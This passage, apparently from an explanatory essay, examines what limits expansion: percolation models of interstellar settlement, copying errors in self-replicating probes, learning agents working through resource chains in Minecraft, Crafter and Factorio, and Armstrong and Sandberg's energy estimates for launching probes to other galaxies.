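Because volume grows with the cube of the range, probes that travel ten times as far can make up for a thousandfold shortage of destinations. The share of destinations that are suitable also depends on what the agent needs. If it needs a living planet like Earth, the share could be tiny. A replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from materials it finds, might need only an asteroid. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that the vast majority of stars in much of the galaxy's disk have bodies suitable for mining. If so, replicators face conditions close to those in the first row of the table.

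### Settlements that can't continue the expansion

Expansion can also stop because too few settlements send out ships of their own. In *The Fermi Paradox*, Landis (1998) models civilizations that can directly settle only stars within a maximum distance. Because messages between stars take so long, each colony soon develops an independent culture. It becomes a colonizing civilization with probability p and a non-colonizing one with probability 1 − p.

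In the model, as described in Cartin's (2014) *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood*, the stars form a cubic lattice, so each has six neighbours. Each colony is founded as either a colonizer, which settles all its neighbours, or a non-colonizer, which settles none, and its type never changes. This makes the model an application of percolation theory, the mathematical study of how connected clusters form when each site in a network is randomly open or closed.

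A colony has at most five neighbours besides the one that founded it. If p is below 1/5, each colonizer produces fewer than one new colonizer on average, so expansion eventually stops. It also stops at higher values of p, because neighbouring colonizers compete for the same empty systems. Below the cubic lattice's critical probability of about 0.312, every settled area is finite and has a border of colonies that send no ships. Above it, settlement can continue without limit, although pockets of empty systems remain behind the border colonies.

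A particular expansion can fail even above the threshold. At p = 0.4, the chance that all six of the first colonies are non-colonizers is 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent.

The same mathematics applies if p is the probability that a system contains the materials for building another ship. Cartin treats p mainly as a measure of motivation, but notes that brown and white dwarfs might be settleable yet lack the spare resources to send out further ships. If only 30 percent of systems contained a material essential for building ships, expansion on the lattice would stop, even if every system was within range of its neighbours and could support a colony.

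Cartin replaces the lattice with the positions of 5,481 known star systems within 40 parsecs, or about 130 light years, of the Sun. If ships can travel at most about 10 light years, the average system has six neighbours within reach. Counting only single stars of roughly the Sun's type, or somewhat dimmer or brighter, raises the distance needed for six neighbours to about 16 light years. In the simulations, settlers often occupied many systems without reaching the Solar System, because their ships had too short a range or too few settlements sent out ships.

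Real stars also form isolated groups, which a regular lattice can't represent. But some of the gaps between groups may exist only in the catalogue. If stars are evenly spread, doubling the radius of a survey should multiply the number of systems by 8, but in Cartin's full data the number grows by a factor of only about 4.4. Astronomers have missed many faint stars at larger distances, and these could be stepping stones between groups that look isolated.

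The other weak point is the rule that a colony never changes type. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, considers the assumptions of the percolation model unnatural. According to Cartin, Wiley proposes that non-colonizing colonies can become colonizers later, or that colonies eventually die and their neighbours can resettle the empty systems. With these changes, no empty pockets remain. The objection is convincing if p represents culture, since a colony with no interest in travel may later develop one, but less convincing if p represents a missing element, which the system will still lack unless someone ships it in.

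### Why moving stars turn confinement into a wait

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues object that most models in which expansion stalls treat stars as stationary, the same objection they made to Newman and Sagan's model. Real stars move, so a settlement with no destination within range can wait until one comes close enough.

The average wait is

1 / (πfρd²v)

where v is the typical speed of the stars relative to one another. As a settled star moves, the region within its probes' range sweeps out a tunnel with a cross-section of πd², and the formula gives the time until the tunnel should contain one new settleable system. With a range of 10 light years and a speed of 30 kilometres per second, the tunnel grows by about 0.03 cubic light years per year. If 1 percent of systems are settleable, there is one for every 43,000 cubic light years or so, which makes the average wait about 1.4 million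 years.

In this example, more than 90 percent of settlements would never have a destination within range if the stars were fixed, but nearly all of them eventually would if the stars moved. An agent that cares only about the final state, as in the Regional Allocation Model, loses nothing by waiting.

But a settlement has to last until it gets an opportunity to expand. If settlements last 100,000 years on average, only about 7 percent will get one. Expansion continues only if each settlement founds more than one successor on average, so in this example settlements would have to last longer than about 1.4 million years. When Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give settlements a finite lifetime, they find that some settleable systems stay empty under certain conditions, and that long-lived clusters of settled systems can be surrounded by large unsettled regions. Distances that would only delay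 a long-lived settlement can therefore stop a short-lived one from expanding.

### Do copying errors stop replicators?

An agent that has the materials and a destination may still stop expanding because its machines get worse with every copy. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) applies an idea from cell biology to replicating probes. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are themselves partly made of protein, so faulty ribosomes can make even faultier ones. Biologists call the resulting collapse an error catastrophe. The same problem arises when a probe's tools cut, weld and measure the parts of the next probe's tools, even if the software remains perfect.

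Kowald illustrates this with a toy model. After n generations, a probe retains a fraction S of its original function, and building the next probe takes T years:

S(n) = qⁿ and T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here q is the fraction of function that survives each copy, k sets the overall speed, and S_d is the level at which replication fails. Kowald assumes that each copy has 5 percent less function than its parent, that replication fails when function falls to 10 percent of the original, and that the first copy takes 500 years. Probes travel at 1 percent of the speed of light between stars 5 light years apart. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000 years. Expansion stops after 45 generations, at 225 light years. Without errors, the probes would cover the same distance in 45,000 years.

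The number of generations is more fundamental here than the distance. Hops of 100 light years, the longest in Barlow's plan, would take the probes 4,500 light years in 45 generations. The result is also very sensitive to accuracy:

| Loss of function per copy | Generations before failure | Distance with 5-light-year hops |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light years |
| 1% | 229 | 1,100 light years |
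| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 light years |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 115,000 light years |

With a loss of 0.01 percent, the probes could travel farther than the width of the galaxy before failing, although they would slow down along the way.

The toy model always ends in failure because each copy inherits all the damage of its predecessors. Living cells avoid this because the error rate of sufficiently accurate ribosomes settles at a stable level. Suppose each copy adds a new error of 1 percent to half of its parent's error. The error is 1 percent in the first copy, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, and it never exceeds 2 percent. If each copy instead adds 1 percent to 1.2 times its parent's error, the errors are 1, 2.2 and about 3.6 percent, and they keep growing. A replicator can therefore continue indefinitely with imperfect tools if it corrects enough of the errors it inherits.

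Ellery proposes protecting the blueprint with error-correcting codes and keeping the manufacturing accurate through precise measurement and calibration. Wiley had already pointed out, in reply to an older worry about dangerous mutations, that computers renew billions of bits thousands of times per second with almost no undetected errors. That supports the claim that a blueprint can survive many copies. It gives less support to the mechanical half of Ellery's proposal, since a perfect blueprint doesn't help a probe whose measuring instruments have become inaccurate. Nobody has built a machine that replicates itself from raw materials for even a few generations, so the loss per copy has never been measured.

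Kowald accepts that sufficiently accurate probes are possible in principle, but argues mainly that no civilization would want to spend the resources to build them. More accuracy requires more checks, equipment and time, and reaching stars 200 light years away takes 40,000 years even without errors. Builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer probes that need fewer resources and copy themselves quickly, even though they eventually fail.

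In Kowald's account, expansion stops because the builders are too impatient to think continuing is worth the resources. A patient agent would keep expanding. To explain why no probes have reached us, Kowald has to assume that every civilization is impatient, because if even one built probes accurate enough to copy themselves indefinitely, they could spread through the galaxy.

### The technology that isn't on the list

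A proof that an agent is confined is only as reliable as the modeller's list of technologies. If the list omits even one technology, the model may understate what the agent can do, and the proof may no longer hold.

Suppose the agent with ore and energy but no smelter can also find clay, and the modeller forgot that a clay furnace can produce a little poor-quality metal. The furnace might be so wasteful that no agent with a smelter would use it, but an agent without one needs it only once. The agent can use the first metal to build a smelter, then use the smelter to make more metal and build a ship. Metal, the smelter and the ship are therefore all attainable, although the model lists them as unattainable.

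Humans likewise hammered naturally occurring copper into tools and smelted ore in furnaces of clay and stone long before they had metal machinery. A model that included modern steelworks, which take steel to build, as the only way to make steel would imply that nobody could ever have made it.

The list should also include natural processes, since a meteorite can deliver metal to an agent that can't make any, and the drift of the stars can bring a destination within range. A modeller can quickly check whether the listed processes keep an agent confined, but no procedure can establish that the list is complete, because it may omit a process nobody has thought of yet.

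Some limits depend less on the list than others. If the ceiling of 12 units in the 12-bit example represented conservation of energy, no new machine could raise it, although an energy source the modeller had overlooked could. The confinement result for the smelter depends more on the list, because no physical law requires a smelter to be made of metal, and a single clay furnace would refute it.

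## How do learning agents cope with long chains of required resources?

The agent in the Regional Allocation Model knows every technology from the start and always finds the best plan. A learning agent has to work out which resources it needs to obtain others, find them in an unfamiliar world and survive long enough to use them. Researchers test these skills in video games, whose rules amount to an explicit list of technologies and their prerequisites.

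The most studied of these games is Minecraft, in which a player gathers wood, stone and ore and crafts them into tools that can mine harder materials. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents' only task was to defeat the Ender Dragon. They wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters, which died 605 times.

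Minecraft has two regions that players can enter only through portals. The Nether portal is built of obsidian. The portal to the End, where the dragon lives, opens when the player places Eyes of Ender in it, and making the eyes requires materials from the Nether. In this run, opening the End portal took twelve eyes.

The agents had iron tools, diamonds and a working Nether portal within two hours, but they opened the End only after 13 hours and 17 minutes. Part of the delay came from losing items they had already collected. One agent burned to death carrying twelve units of blaze powder, an ingredient of the eyes. Another drowned with all twelve finished eyes, and a teammate recovered them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. The agents spent the last 14 hours on the dragon, although they eventually climbed pillars of dirt to reach the crystals that healed it.

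This was a single run on Easy difficulty. Faldor and colleagues believe it is the first completion by AI agents without game-specific tools written by humans. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* mentions two earlier dragon kills with more help, one of them by a Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made tools.

The Gemini agents had some help from Mineflayer, a standard programming library for Minecraft bots, which can look up nearby blocks even when they are buried. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this access matters. They gave language models an hour of game time to progress towards the End, with tools that could target either any block in the surrounding area or only blocks the agent had seen or touched.

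With the restricted tools, three mid-sized models made an iron pickaxe in 82 to 92 percent of runs but reached a diamond in only 32 to 40 percent. They reached a diamond in 76 to 94 percent of runs with the unrestricted tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model, found diamonds in 72 percent of runs with the restricted tools but obtained obsidian in only 12 percent and never entered the Nether.

### From wood to a diamond

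The diamond comes at the end of a chain of twelve items. Under the game's standard recipes, the chain looks like this:

| Item | Uses up | Also requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | – | – |
| 2. Planks (4) | 1 log | – |
| 3. Sticks (4) | 2 planks | – |
| 4. Crafting table | 4 planks | – |
| 5. Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| 6. Cobblestone | – | wooden pickaxe |
| 7. Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | crafting table |
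| 8. Iron ore | – | stone pickaxe |
| 9. Furnace | 8 cobblestone | crafting table |
| 10. Iron ingot | 1 iron ore, fuel | furnace |
| 11. Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| 12. Diamond | – | iron pickaxe |

Four logs, 11 pieces of cobblestone and three of iron ore are enough for the whole chain, including fuel, if no tool wears out, but the agent has to get them in the right order.

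When the game is treated as a decision problem, its state consists of the blocks of the world, the player's position and health, and the number of each item in the player's inventory. Crafting follows the counting rule of a Petri net, but any required table or furnace must also be nearby. Digging also depends on the inventory, since a player who breaks diamond ore with a stone pickaxe destroys the ore and gets nothing. The agent sees only part of the state and doesn't know where the ore is.

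Researchers count the steps differently. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) lists 10 milestones up to a diamond, while *StructAgent* (2026) counts about 11 sub-tasks for iron items alone. It is therefore safer to compare steps within one experiment than depths across experiments.

### Learning the chain without examples

DreamerV3 learns by trial and error and starts with no knowledge of Minecraft's recipes, unlike a language model, whose training text probably includes them. It trains a neural network to predict the results of its actions, then practises on sequences the network predicts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples or a hand-designed curriculum. *Nature* published a version of the paper in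 2025.

DreamerV3's inputs are a small image and the player's inventory, health, hunger and breath. Each episode takes place in a new world and lasts until the player dies or 30 minutes (36,000 steps) have passed. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each of the twelve items. Hafner and colleagues simplified digging because an agent exploring at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break a block.

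All ten agents trained with DreamerV3 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. No agent trained with three older algorithms did, though several got as far as an iron pickaxe. But at the end of training, DreamerV3 still obtained a diamond in only 0.4 percent of episodes. Its average return was 9.1, compared with 5.1 to 7.1 for the older algorithms, so it typically completed about nine of the twelve milestones.

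Rewards for intermediate items matter a great deal. DreamerV3 discounts future rewards by 0.3 percent per step, at 20 steps per second, so an item ten seconds away keeps about 55 percent of its value and an item a minute away about 3 percent. A diamond 20 minutes away, roughly the time an experienced human needs to get one, keeps less than 10⁻³¹ of its value. A perfect planner with no other source of reward would still pursue the diamond, but a learning algorithm could hardly detect such a small value, so in practice the agent chops wood because it is rewarded for collecting wood.

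### Where success drops

Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, shows most clearly how well agents succeed at each step. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) defines 22 achievements in the game, and an agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. Trying to craft something without the required materials has no effect.

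Hafner trained each agent for a million steps and recorded the share of training episodes in which it unlocked each achievement. The agents included DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and Plan2Explore, which receives no reward from the game and seeks out situations predicted to provide new information.

| Achievement | Random actions | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
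| Collect wood | 24.4% | 46.8% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 16.3% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 3.3% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.5% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26% |
| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12% |

Success falls with depth in every column, but not at a steady rate. If an agent had a 90 percent chance of completing each step, its success would fall gradually, reaching 28 percent after twelve steps. DreamerV2 instead does fairly well up to stone but almost never makes a stone pickaxe, which requires only wood, stone and a nearby table. The language models in EviCraft also do well until the diamond step.

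These scores are now out of date, but the later steps in the chain still separate strong agents from weak ones. *Embodied Graph* (2026) reports that its agent does about as well as others on Crafter's early achievements and clearly better on those that need several rounds of collecting and crafting.

### Why do the agents fail?

DreamerV2 struggled to make a stone pickaxe mainly because it didn't explore enough. It often had the materials within reach, but it had to find the right combination by chance before it could learn that the combination earned a reward. When Hafner trained it for 50 million steps instead of one million, it occasionally even made iron tools.

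The language models in EviCraft have a different problem with exploration. They could identify what they needed but couldn't find it, even though their instructions included the depths at which ores occur and a method of mining for diamonds. To isolate the problem, Yi and colleagues cut the chain into eleven stages and supplied the prerequisites for each. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts at stages without a hidden target, such as crafting from surface materials. At stages that required finding something hidden, it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts, but in 125 of 150 when its tools could locate buried blocks. The isolated stages all took place in one world, so the exact rates may not carry over to others.

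Failures to plan are easier to see in Factorio, a game about building automated factories. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) had six language models write programs that place drills, furnaces and assembling machines. In "lab-play", a model had 128 interactions to build a production line for a given item, usually at a rate of 16 per minute. It started with enough equipment and all technologies unlocked.

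The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 21.9 percent of attempts, and the weakest, GPT-4o-Mini, in 5.2 percent. Success fell as recipes became more complex. Even the strongest models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when an item had over three ingredients. Some failures came from poor spatial reasoning, such as leaving no room for connections, and others from poor debugging, as when GPT-4o repeated the same mistake for 78 steps in a row.

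In "open-play", the models had 5,000 steps to build the largest factory they could. Research uses up resources before it unlocks better machines, so it poses the same kind of choice as an initial resource requirement. Only Claude consistently put resources into research. After about 3,000 steps it began using electric drills, and its production score rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Gemini 2 spent about 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. These models date from around 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

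The minimum time needed to complete a chain explains little of the agents' failure in Minecraft. The three mid-sized models in EviCraft typically had an iron pickaxe after 11 to 16 minutes, which left most of the hour for finding a diamond. Doubling the time raised DeepSeek's success at the diamond only from 32 to 46 percent. The time limit was workable, since thirty people using the same restricted tools found the diamond in 22 of 30 attempts at that stage, compared with 11 of 30 for the model. The human record for finishing the whole game in a random world is under seven minutes, and the Gemini team took more than 200 times as long.

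In Factorio, the minimum time matters more. A rocket requires about 10 million units of raw resources, and an early factory processes about 30 per minute, so an agent that never expanded its factory would need about 230 days of game time to build one. The delay depends mostly on how fast production grows, as in the two-process economy.

These explanations do not cover every failure. When Yi and colleagues placed an armed agent inside a Nether fortress, it succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts. Revealing every target to its tools raised that only to 7 of 30, and the agent died in the other 23.

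### Did the agents choose to gather resources?

An agent that is rewarded for collecting iron doesn't test the instrumental convergence thesis, because collecting iron is part of its goal. The experiments differ in how directly they ask for the prerequisites:

| Experiment | What the agent is rewarded for or told to do | Are the prerequisites part of the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter, DreamerV2 | unlock 22 achievements | yes, a reward for each |
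| Crafter, Plan2Explore | seek new information | no, but new items can provide it |
| DreamerV3 | obtain 12 items | yes, a reward for each |
| Factorio, lab-play | produce one item at a set rate | the parts are needed, but the technologies are supplied |
| Factorio, open-play | build the largest factory | yes, production is the goal |
| EviCraft | progress towards the End | no separate reward, but the agent receives mining advice |
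| Gemini team | defeat the Ender Dragon | no |

Other recent work has similar limits. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the agent follows a series of prompts through intermediate tasks towards a diamond. *Factoriax* (2026), a simulator in the style of Factorio, rewards agents for making the parts of a rocket as well as the rocket itself. The Minecraft agents in *Embodied Graph* already have the tools they need, so they skip most of the chain.

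Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their environment could be used to study instrumental convergence. Open-play can't be used for this as it stands, because every agent in it is told to expand.

The Gemini run is the best evidence here that an agent will pursue prerequisites nobody listed for it. Its instructions named only the dragon and contained no game strategy, yet the agents gathered iron, obsidian and blaze powder. Reaching the dragon requires opening the End, so the run shows that capable agents can work backwards from a goal that needs a long chain, but not how many goals need one. Theorems about varied goals address that question. An experiment could too, by giving agents many different goals, including some achievable with wood alone, and counting how many agents mined iron anyway.

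Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which a vaguer goal produced less ambitious behaviour. Researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents three hours to build a thriving civilization. After zombies killed many of them on the first night, the agents abandoned many of their ambitious early projects and became cautious. Four of them once spent 11 minutes appointing someone to apply one piece of fertilizer.

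## What would expansion into space require, according to physical estimates?

Nobody has a complete list of what travel to other stars requires, unlike in Minecraft, where every recipe is listed and every ingredient exists somewhere in the game's world. Researchers instead use exploratory engineering, in which they ask what machines known physics permits and then judge which of those a future civilization could build.

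The best-known estimate, from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), is very optimistic. They argue that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every reachable galaxy. The two wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox by showing how many galaxies are close enough for someone to have reached Earth from them. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task they can perform.

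### A replicator the size of a few acorns

Each probe carries a replicator to an asteroid or planet. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator has a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They don't derive this figure from a design, and existing proposals vary widely. The smallest proposed molecular assembler would have a mass of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, while the replicator in a probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 has a mass of 500 tonnes.

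They use the acorn as a guide, since it can weigh only a gram and yet builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Storing the blueprints wouldn't be a problem, because by the estimate they use, all the data in the human world would fit into about 3 grams at the density of DNA.

An acorn falls on wet soil and takes its carbon from the air. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that extracting materials from an asteroid would be harder for a replicator, but they expect lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry to make up for this.

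### Fuel for slowing down

A launcher at home can accelerate the probe, but the probe has to bring its own means of stopping. If it uses a rocket, the relativistic rocket equation determines how much fuel it needs:

m₀ / m₁ = exp( artanh(v/c) / (u/c) )

Here m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the mass after braking, v is the speed the probe has to lose, u is the rocket's exhaust speed and c is the speed of light. The ratio grows exponentially because the probe has to slow down its unburned fuel as well as the replicator.

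Armstrong and Sandberg assume exhaust speeds of 57 percent of the speed of light for antimatter, 8.4 percent for fusion and 4 percent for fission. A 30-gram replicator then needs a probe with the following mass:

| Speed before braking | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 79 g | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% | 208 g | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tonnes |

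The last figure is about 1.5 times the mass of Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg choose one speed for each engine and round up. This gives antimatter probes of 5 kilograms at 99 percent of the speed of light, fusion probes of 15 tonnes at 80 percent, and fission probes of 35 tonnes at 50 percent.

They admit that their claim to be conservative is weakest here. Halving the exhaust speed squares the mass ratio, so the fission probe would grow from 31 tonnes to 32 million tonnes. The forum post *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* credits Oliver Habryka with noticing that a real rocket might fail to turn nearly all the energy of fission into thrust. Habryka also found that a fission-fragment rocket might reach exhaust speeds of 3 to 5 percent of the speed of light, but nobody has built one. A chemical rocket, with an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second, would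 need more mass than the observable universe contains to slow even a tiny probe from 10 percent of the speed of light.

A probe might be able to slow down without a rocket. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (Muehlhauser 2014), Sandberg describes a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas near the destination. Its designers calculated that it could slow a probe from 99 percent of the speed of light to interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. In the talk *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) describes another method, in which the probe releases its payload with a sail attached and slows it with a laser. The rocket equation doesn't apply to the payload because it doesn't have to carry fuel.

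### What the six hours pay for

Some probes will hit dust on the way. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a particle of about a billionth of a gram would hit with that much energy. On their estimate of intergalactic dust, about 1 probe in 31 would reach the most distant targets at that speed, so they allow for 40 probes per galaxy, compared with two at the lower speeds.

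| | Fission, 50% of light speed | Fusion, 80% | Antimatter, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes | 231 million | 1.5 billion | 165 billion |
| Total energy | 1.1 × 10²⁹ joules | 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules | 5.3 × 10²⁹ joules |
| Time using the whole Sun | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |

These times assume that collectors surround the Sun and turn a third of its light into usable power, and that launchers turn half of that power into motion. The fusion case takes six hours of the Sun's output, of which one hour's worth becomes the probes' kinetic energy and the rest is lost in these conversions.

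The antimatter case also assumes that antimatter can be made very efficiently. If only a millionth of the energy went into the antimatter, making enough would take about 19 years of the collectors' output.

The six-hour figure expresses the energy required and isn't a realistic timetable, since launching 1.5 billion probes in that time would require 70,000 launches every second. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that it would make practically no difference if the launches took 15 years.

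### The length of the gun

The preprint gives little detail about the launchers. It proposes coilguns, in which a row of electromagnetic coils pulls the probe along without touching it. At an acceleration of 100,000 times Earth's gravity, a coilgun would need to be about 14 million kilometres long to reach 50 percent of the speed of light, 61 million to reach 80 percent (slightly more than Mercury's average distance from the Sun) and 560 million to reach 99 percent. A probe that could tolerate only a tenth of that acceleration would need a coilgun ten times as long.

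Sandberg describes such launchers as feasible but cumbersome. He now prefers lasers, which can push a reflective probe over a long distance without a barrel. However, an imperfect mirror heats up, and the beam spreads with distance. He suggests keeping the beam narrow with a long line of very thin lenses in space, though he and his colleagues had not yet fully worked out the idea.

### Dust inside the galaxy

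Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly to their targets instead of hopping from star to star. Two or three generations of replicators could then reach nearly every star, so the copying errors that Kowald describes would hardly matter. Even if each copy lost 5 percent of its parent's function, the third successive copy would retain 86 percent of the original's.

Crossing a galaxy directly is harder than crossing the space between galaxies, because dust inside a galaxy can be a few million times denser. Sandberg estimates that a fast, unshielded probe could typically travel only about 1,000 parsecs (3,300 light years) through this dust. The chance of survival falls exponentially with distance, so getting one such probe across 100,000 light years would take about 20 trillion launches. Stopping every 3,300 light years to build new probes would avoid the need for so many launches, but it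 would take about 30 generations of probes, enough for copying errors to matter again.

Sandberg thinks, based on an informal, unpublished analysis, that atomically precise shielding could solve the problem. Probes slower than about 10 percent of the speed of light are much less vulnerable.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg propose collecting most of the Sun's light with a swarm of separate collectors, mostly thin mirrors, made from the planet Mercury. At first, one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface powers mines and launchers, which send material into orbit, where factories turn it into collectors. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up mining.

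The preprint assumes that a third of the collected sunlight arrives as usable power, that a tenth of this power lifts material off Mercury, that half the material is suitable for collectors, and that each load takes five years to process and put in place. It concludes that the planet would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

A rough calculation from the same assumptions gives about 27 to 35 years for dismantling Mercury, a range that includes the preprint's figure. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre, so the first panels supply 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts lift material. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 megajoules, so the launchers lift 33 kilograms per second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that makes about 670 square kilometres of collectors. Dismantling takes about 27 years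 if each five-year batch starts working all at once, and about 35 if every load has to wait its full five years.

(The calculation appears in the preprint of March 2013. According to a reader who compared it with the journal article, the published version cuts the eight-page section on the launch to one paragraph and leaves out the dismantling of Mercury.)

Energy is the only scarce input in this calculation. The mines, factories and launchers would also have to multiply several hundredfold every five years, and the preprint doesn't show how they could. In his talk, Armstrong says "the main assumption" is a closed loop in which collectors power the production of more collectors. This loop makes growth exponential, so even an inefficient process finishes quickly. Nobody could dismantle Mercury in a reasonable time without it.

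### Would the machines melt?

Heat is a serious problem for the 31-year schedule. Lifting most of Mercury in four years takes an average of about 1.4 × 10²² watts. If lifting used a tenth of the power supplied and the rest became heat at the planet's surface, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate that heat away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

If the machines needed a surface no hotter than 1,000 kelvin, dismantling the planet would take about 200,000 years. Even if the waste heat were only a tenth of the energy used for lifting, it would take about 2,000 years. Using radiators much larger than the planet or processing most of the material in orbit could shorten this.

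The collectors convert sunlight into other forms of power before sending it to Mercury, so the plan does not break the second law of thermodynamics in the way some critics claim. They argue that no arrangement of mirrors can make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface, but this limit does not apply to the converted power. The equipment on Mercury still has to get rid of its waste heat.

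A better reply is that the launch doesn't require dismantling a planet. The preprint's collectors average half a millimetre of iron, although its likely design is a film about 0.001 millimetres thick on a framework. The film for a complete swarm would need only a thousandth of Mercury's mass, and Armstrong suggests using a large asteroid. A partial swarm would also be enough. With a ten-thousandth of the collectors, the launch would take about seven years instead of six hours. Heat therefore makes the Mercury schedule implausible but has little effect on whether an agent could eventually launch the probes.

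### What if the replicator is much heavier?

Armstrong says many people consider the 30-gram replicator ridiculous, though he can't tell whether they think it is too heavy or too light. If 30 grams is too light, the error matters a lot, because each extra gram of replicator adds more than a tonne to a fission probe.

Nuclear engines are also hard to shrink. A bare sphere of uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. A reflector lowers that amount, but an ordinary fission engine couldn't keep running until only 30 grams remained.

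Armstrong and Sandberg treat Freitas's 500-tonne replicator as an upper limit. Freitas built on an earlier starship study and NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory, and worked out every stage of replication with cautious assumptions. His probe runs on fusion and takes 500 years to copy itself, largely because it accumulates fuel slowly.

For fission probes at half the speed of light, the requirements grow with the replicator's mass as follows:

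| Replicator | Mass of each probe | Launch time using the whole Sun | Uranium needed, relative to Mercury's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g | 35 tonnes | 30 minutes | 0.3% |
| 50 kg | 58,000 tonnes | 34 days | about 4 times |
| 500 tonnes | 580 million tonnes | 938 years | about 43,000 times |

The launch times for the lightest and heaviest replicators come from the preprint, and the uranium column is calculated here from its estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium. With the heaviest replicator, the Sun supplies enough energy for the launches within a thousand years, but the uranium runs out almost immediately. An agent could use less uranium by sending far fewer probes, for example by aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there, or by braking another way.

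At a slower 10 percent of the speed of light, the same fission engine can stop a 500-tonne replicator with a probe of only about 6,300 tonnes. A launcher that is 50 percent efficient would need about nine years of humanity's present energy use to launch it, based on Ellery's figure of 20 terawatts. A journey of 10 light years would take a century. Settling nearby stars therefore has far smaller physical requirements than reaching distant galaxies quickly, even with a heavy replicator.

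### The parts a factory can't make

A replicator needs more than energy and raw materials, because it has to make every part of its copies. Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of a factory's own parts, usually measured by mass, that it can make from local materials.

Suppose a lunar factory makes 96 percent of its own mass and imports the rest from Earth. Each imported tonne then supports 25 tonnes of new factory. If the factory makes 99 percent of its mass, each imported tonne supports 100 tonnes, and at 99.9 percent it supports 1,000, so the last few percent matter more than the rest. But if Earth sends a fixed 100 tonnes a year, the 96 percent factory can grow by only 2,500 tonnes a year, however large it already is. The fixed supply of controllers limited growth in the same way in the earlier example.

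Importing parts is tolerable on the Moon, but a probe at another star can't be resupplied. If a 500-tonne replicator has 99 percent closure and brings 50 tonnes of spares, it and its descendants can build ten copies in total before the spares run out and replication stops.

The missing parts are likely to be precise and hard to make, such as computer chips and bearings. Adding a chip factory may not help much, because the replicator would also have to make the factory's thousands of demanding parts. Robot manufacturing on Earth already has a similar bottleneck. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that most components don't limit production, but that the supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, currently limits it to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is about 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to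 demand.

A designer can sometimes replace a part that is hard to make with a cruder one. Armstrong and Sandberg considered a "steampunk" design in case Mercury lacked the elements for large solar cells. In this design, iron mirrors heat boilers that drive turbines. It would be heavier, but the replicator could make more of its parts locally.

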